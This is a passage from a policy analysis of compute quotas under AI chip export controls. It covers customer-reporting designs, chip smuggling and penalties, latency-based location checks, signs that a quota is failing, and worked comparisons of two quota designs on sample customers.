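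This protects privacy well but leaves a large gap. If providers list only customers above 80% of the limit, a company could rent 6,000 H100s, almost eight times the limit, by renting 600 from each of ten providers, and never appear on a list. Listing customers above 10% would close most of the gap, but providers would then be comparing many more harmless customers.

**A license that the customer holds** prevents use above the quota. Validated end user status for foreign data centers is a partial precedent, since the operator needs only one approval. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask applicants for detailed information about their customers.

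A customer could show the same license to several providers, so this method also needs some form of central register to track how much of the allowance remains. Customers would have to disclose their plans when they applied, and an understaffed agency could delay them for months. However, the government would hold data only on companies that wanted large amounts of compute, and a provider could check a license without learning which competitors had also supplied the customer.

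A central register with a fairly low reporting threshold is probably the best choice for a limit on rival companies. Officials could also require a license for the few customers whose requests are large enough to justify individual review. Mutual reporting is a reasonable temporary measure while a government builds the register, but it depends on companies policing customers they want to keep.

### Smuggled chips and the penalties for diversion

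A company that cannot rent enough chips legally may buy smuggled ones, which don't appear in cloud providers' records. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. That sum would buy roughly 5,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, and together they would have nearly seven times the TPP of the November threshold. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth about $390 million, which suppliers had sent on to Malaysia.

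Known cases of chip smuggling are probably a small part of the total. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales.

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation, according to Compute Law Blog, but the law allows a fine of twice the transaction's value if that is higher. The second limit matters much more for AI chips. Renting out 1,000 H100s at $2.65 an hour each brings in $63,600 a day, so a provider could earn back the fixed amount in six days. For a $31 million chip sale, the maximum fine is $62 million. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

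The transaction's value is less clear when a data center rents chips it already owns to a Chinese company. A provider might argue that the relevant value is one month's rent, while BIS might use the price of the chips. Regulators could avoid the dispute by basing the fine on the compute supplied above the limit.

Banking history suggests that actual fines matter more than legal maximums. Egan and Heim report that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reports increased sharply. Customers also became more evasive, so a government should look for splitting as soon as it begins to enforce a quota.

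BIS has to find violations before it can punish them. CNAS reported that the agency had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries with new license requirements. The $450 million budget the administration requested for 2027 would help, but new investigators need training. For comparison, Egan and Heim put the 2024 budget of the Treasury's financial crimes agency at $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. That agency also has decades of experience with reports from banks.

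Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. These two policies can conflict. A provider that cannot find out whether its Chinese customers share one threshold may break the rule by accident, and BIS will then spend time investigating a mistake it could have prevented with a short answer.

The government could also pay employees to report violations, as it does in finance. Egan and Heim recommend this because a provider knows much more about its machines than a regulator does. An employee may notice that three supposedly unrelated customers share an engineer, which would not appear in a billing report.

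### Providers outside the United States

Heim and Egan warned that if KYC duties applied only to American cloud companies, customers could move to foreign ones, and American companies could transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. The November 2026 rule largely avoids this problem because it applies to American chips wherever they are and whoever owns them.

Enforcement abroad is still difficult. BIS can't search an office in Kuala Lumpur without the local government's help or the company's consent. Its strongest threat is to stop the supply of chips. In the rule, BIS warns that it may put foreign violators on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. That threat would matter little to a shell company that plans to close after one deal, and hardly at all to a provider that uses only Chinese chips.

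Agreements with other governments would help more than threats alone. Egan and Heim suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards. Banks apply extra checks to customers from those countries. A similar body for compute could agree on one definition of an ultimate parent and one form for reporting use. This would also make national registers easier to combine.

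### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that its owner cannot copy. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

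The division by 2 accounts for the return journey. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers. It could be in southern Malaysia, but not in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. That December, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers will not install optional software, so a government would have to make installation a condition of sale.

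Owners could still disconnect their chips from the internet. The government would then know only that a chip had stopped replying, which might mean that smugglers had moved it or it had broken. The government could require the owner to explain missing replies, and could send an inspector if too many chips stopped replying at once. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also reply in its place from a computer in Malaysia while the chip was in Shanghai.

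If a chip reports its location, some buyers will worry that it also has hidden functions. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in one of its chips, and the company denied that its products contained back doors. Publishing the location-reporting software would let customers check that it sends only a signed reply.

Location checks would help against smuggling, but not against the cloud deals that prompted the November rule. ByteDance's chips in Norway were where the provider said they were. A government therefore needs location checks for the chips and KYC checks for the people renting them.

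### Signs that a quota is failing

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and asks how the government will measure success. The number of seizures is a poor measure, since a rise could mean better policing or more smuggling. Several other signs would be more informative, although each could have an innocent explanation:

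| Sign | What may be wrong | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers use slightly less than the limit | They are splitting their use | They are deliberately keeping their projects small |
| Small contracts with companies from the rival state rise quickly | They are spreading work among providers | Demand for ordinary AI services is growing |
| A country imports more chips than its data centers can power | Someone is moving chips elsewhere | New data centers are about to open |
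| Smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones | Smuggling has become easy | Demand has fallen because a better chip is available |
| A restricted developer trains a model that needs more compute than its known supply | It has a hidden source of chips | It has found a more efficient method |
| Officials receive many reports but investigate few | The agency lacks staff | Most of the reports are harmless |

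Comparing a country's chip imports with its power capacity is one of the easiest checks to make. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s need 140 megawatts. A country that imports that many but has only 50 megawatts of suitable capacity cannot be running most of them.

To use the first two signs, a government needs data on customers below the limit, and the November rule does not systematically provide that data. BIS could ask a sample of data centers for anonymous totals before and after February 17, 2027, when existing services need a license. If the amount of compute rented to Chinese companies stayed the same while the number of contracts tripled, the rule would mostly have changed how those companies place their orders.

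## Two quota designs tested on sample customers

The unit, the period and the aggregation rule affect one another, so it helps to test complete designs on the same set of customers. These two are illustrations, not recommendations. Design A is a capacity limit of 12,000,000 TPP at any one time, or about 758 H100s. Design B is a cumulative limit of 1.64 million H100-hours in any 90 days. Under either design, a customer that exceeds the limit needs a license.

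The two limits allow the same amount of compute to a customer that never pauses:

758 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 1,637,280 H100-hours

Design A uses the number from the November 2026 US rule but counts one customer's total chips rather than what a data center provides. Both designs initially apply to customers of any nationality. The FLOP figures again assume 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, so an H100 performs about 1.425 × 10^18 FLOP an hour.

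### Five customers

The first customer rents 3,000 H100s for a single burst of 20 days, which works out as follows:

- 3,000 × 15,832 = 47.5 million TPP, almost four times Design A's limit
- 3,000 × 24 × 20 = 1.44 million H100-hours, 12% below Design B's limit
- 1.44 million × 1.425 × 10^18 = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The same steps give the results for the other four:

| Customer | Peak TPP | H100-hours in its busiest 90 days | Over A? | Over B? | FLOP in a year |
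|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 H100s for 20 days | 47.5 million | 1.44 million | Yes | No | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 900 H100s, idle half the time | 14.2 million | 0.97 million | Yes | No | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| 700 H100s all year | 11.1 million | 1.51 million | No | No | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Five affiliates with 300 H100s each: one affiliate | 4.7 million | 0.65 million | No | No | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Five affiliates with 300 H100s each: whole group | 23.7 million | 3.24 million | Yes | Yes | 1.9 × 10^25 |
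| 500 H100s at each of two providers: one provider | 7.9 million | 1.08 million | No | No | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 500 H100s at each of two providers: both providers | 15.8 million | 2.16 million | Yes | Yes | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The burst customer could be a university team with a deadline. It could stay within Design A by running the same job on 750 chips, but the job would take 80 days instead of 20. The rent would be about $3.8 million either way, at the $2.65 per chip-hour that Spheron lists.

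Design B spares that team the delay, but it also spares a developer in a hurry. Any customer may use 1.64 million H100-hours before the limit applies. That is enough for 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three-quarters of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A customer with 10,000 H100s would use up that allowance in a week and could do so again 90 days later.

Under Design B, the customer whose 900 chips sit idle half the time would exceed the limit if the rule counted the 1.94 million hours it reserves, but not if it counted the 0.97 million hours it uses. Design A doesn't have this ambiguity, because an idle chip has the same TPP as a busy one. Design A also doesn't restrict this customer much. If the customer can spread its jobs more evenly, it could return 143 chips and do all its work on the remaining 757, which would be busy about 59% of the time.

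The customer with 700 H100s stays at 92% of both limits and uses more than four times as much compute in a year as the burst customer. A longer counting period would not put it over the limit, because Design B's limit, extended to a year at the same rate, would allow 6.65 million H100-hours and this customer uses 6.13 million. Only a lower limit would constrain it. Both designs therefore miss the heaviest user among the customers that don't split their use, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to limit a rival's total compute.

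The affiliates and the customer with two providers use the most compute, more than 10^25 FLOP a year in each case. Their results depend on whether someone adds up their use, not on whether the government chose Design A or Design B. One provider can add up the affiliates' use if they all rent from it, but adding up the other customer's use requires records from both providers.

Even with perfect records, Design B takes effect late. The five affiliates together would reach the limit on day 46, and the customer with two providers on day 69.

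The two designs give different results mainly for medium-sized customers. Known Chinese rentals are so large that either design would apply to them almost at once, as long as the rule weights newer chips by their TPP. ByteDance's B200s in Norway, for example, would reach Design B's limit in 13 days. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300s at an Nscale site in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes. Those chips would total 324 million TPP and reach the limit in a little over three days. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) describes a much bigger rental in Southeast Asia. Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips it involves, but 100,000 H100s would reach Design B's limit of 1.64 million H100-hours in less than 17 hours.

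### Changing who the customer is

The limits described so far apply to everyone. A government that mainly wants to restrict one rival would add a test of where the chips are, who the customer is, or both.

To isolate the effect of that test, give four customers the same job of 1,000 H100s for 90 days. It comes to 15.8 million TPP and 2.16 million H100-hours, which is over both limits, and costs about $5.7 million at $2.65 an hour. The customers are:

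- a Japanese university that rents chips in Japan
- a Polish startup that rents chips in Malaysia
- the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, which rents chips in Norway
- a Thai reseller that rents chips in Thailand and passes them on to 50 local firms, with 20 chips each

Under the location test, the limit applies only to chips in a country of concern or in one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, which include Malaysia and Thailand. Under the headquarters test, it applies only if the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a country of concern. The table shows who needs a license for the full job:

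| Customer | Limit on everyone | Location test | Headquarters test | Either test | Both tests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese university | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Polish startup | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore subsidiary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thai reseller | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Nobody has published good figures for how long these licenses take, so this example uses 60 days. A customer that can't wait that long can change the job instead. Under Design A, it could use 750 chips for 120 days and finish 30 days late. Under Design B, it could run all 1,000 chips for 68 days, stop until its earliest hours drop out of the 90-day window, and finish around day 112, about eight days sooner than under Design A. If it had to keep paying for the chips during the 22-day pause, that would add about $1.4 million.

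The **Japanese university** avoids all of this under any of the country tests. A headquarters test still requires it to show the provider who controls it, but a public university should be able to do that with a short form. If the limit applied to everyone, a grant might run out or a researcher might leave while the university waited for its license.

The **Polish startup** has no Chinese owner, but the location test requires it to get a license because its chips are in Malaysia. It could rent in Norway instead, but that could cost more. The Oracle deal that Downing describes works out at about $1.60 per chip-hour, an estimated 43% below standard H100 rates, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80. If the startup paid $1.60 in Malaysia and $2.80 in Norway, moving would raise its bill from $3.5 million to $6.0 million. That is close to a worst case, because Tencent probably got much of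 its discount for ordering 100,000 chips.

A lighter requirement would help the startup more than a different location would. Stan notes that American companies in the five countries can already file monthly reports instead of getting a license. If a government gave companies from allied countries the same option, the startup would file three reports during its job instead of waiting two months.

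The **Singapore subsidiary** is the customer that a government trying to restrict China wants to limit, but the location test misses it. Listing more countries doesn't solve the problem, because the subsidiary could move its rental to an unlisted country.

The headquarters test does cover the subsidiary, even when its work is harmless. If the subsidiary were translating video games, it would still have to wait for a license or use fewer chips.

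The **Thai reseller** needs a license under the location test because of the size of its order. All 50 of its customers would wait, even though each has only 317,000 TPP, less than 3% of Design A's limit. Under the headquarters test, none of them waits, but the reseller has to identify every customer's ultimate parent. If that takes three hours per customer, which is a guess, one employee would need 150 hours, or about four weeks.

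That work is necessary because the list of customers may be misleading. If 40 of the 50 firms belonged to one Chinese group, the group would have 800 chips, which amount to 12.7 million TPP and 1.73 million H100-hours over 90 days. It would exceed both limits, but a provider that checked only the reseller's headquarters would find a Thai company.

The last two columns of the table differ only in whether the rule joins the headquarters and location tests with "or" or "and". With "or", the rule covers the Singapore subsidiary but also delays the Polish startup and the Thai reseller. With "and", it covers none of the four customers. The "and" version would still apply to Tencent's planned lease in Indonesia, since Tencent is a Chinese company and Indonesia is one of the five countries, but Tencent could avoid it by leasing in Norway. The November rule is closer to "or", although its headquarters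 test applies to renting compute and its location test applies to sending chips to the five countries.

In this sample, the headquarters test does best, since it restricts the one customer with a Chinese parent and nobody else. A location test is more useful in countries where company records are poor or officials can't check them. A government would need data from providers to estimate how many real startups and resellers a quota would delay, since these four customers are invented.

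### Halving and doubling the limits

To see how much the results depend on the exact numbers, go back to the five original customers, with no country test. Halving the limits gives 6,000,000 TPP for Design A and 820,000 H100-hours for Design B. Doubling them gives 24,000,000 TPP and 3.28 million H100-hours. The table shows who exceeds each limit:

| Customer | A: half | A: original | A: double | B: half | B: original | B: double |
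|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 H100s for 20 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 900 H100s, idle half the time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 700 H100s all year | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| One of five affiliates | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| All five affiliates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One of two providers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both providers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

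Halving the limits changes six of the 14 original results. The customer with 700 H100s now exceeds both designs' limits, as does the customer with two providers, even if each provider counts only its own chips. The burst customer and the one with idle chips now exceed Design B's limit as well as Design A's. The two designs now give the same result in every row, so choosing between a capacity limit and a cumulative one doesn't change which of these customers need a license. It still affects when they need one, since the burst customer would exceed Design A's limit on its first day but Design B's only on day 12.

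Doubling the limits changes five results, all from "yes" to "no". Only the burst customer still exceeds a limit, and only under Design A. Even combined, the five affiliates fall just below both limits. Sixteen more H100s would put the group back over Design A's limit, so the group's result reflects the sample more than the design.

Halving the limit does little against a company willing to split its use among subsidiaries. A group with 1,500 H100s can stay within the original Design A by dividing them between two subsidiaries, if nobody combines the subsidiaries' totals. With the limit halved, it needs only four subsidiaries. A government that could make only one improvement would usually do better to trace ownership than to lower the limit.

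A lower limit can also slow down legitimate users. With half of Design A's limit and no country test, the Japanese university could run its job on only 378 chips without a license, so the job would take about 238 days instead of 90. With twice Design A's limit, it could use all 1,000 chips and finish on time. Under a headquarters test, the university would finish in 90 days at any of the three limits, so a government that can verify ownership can set a low limit for a rival's companies without slowing down its allies.
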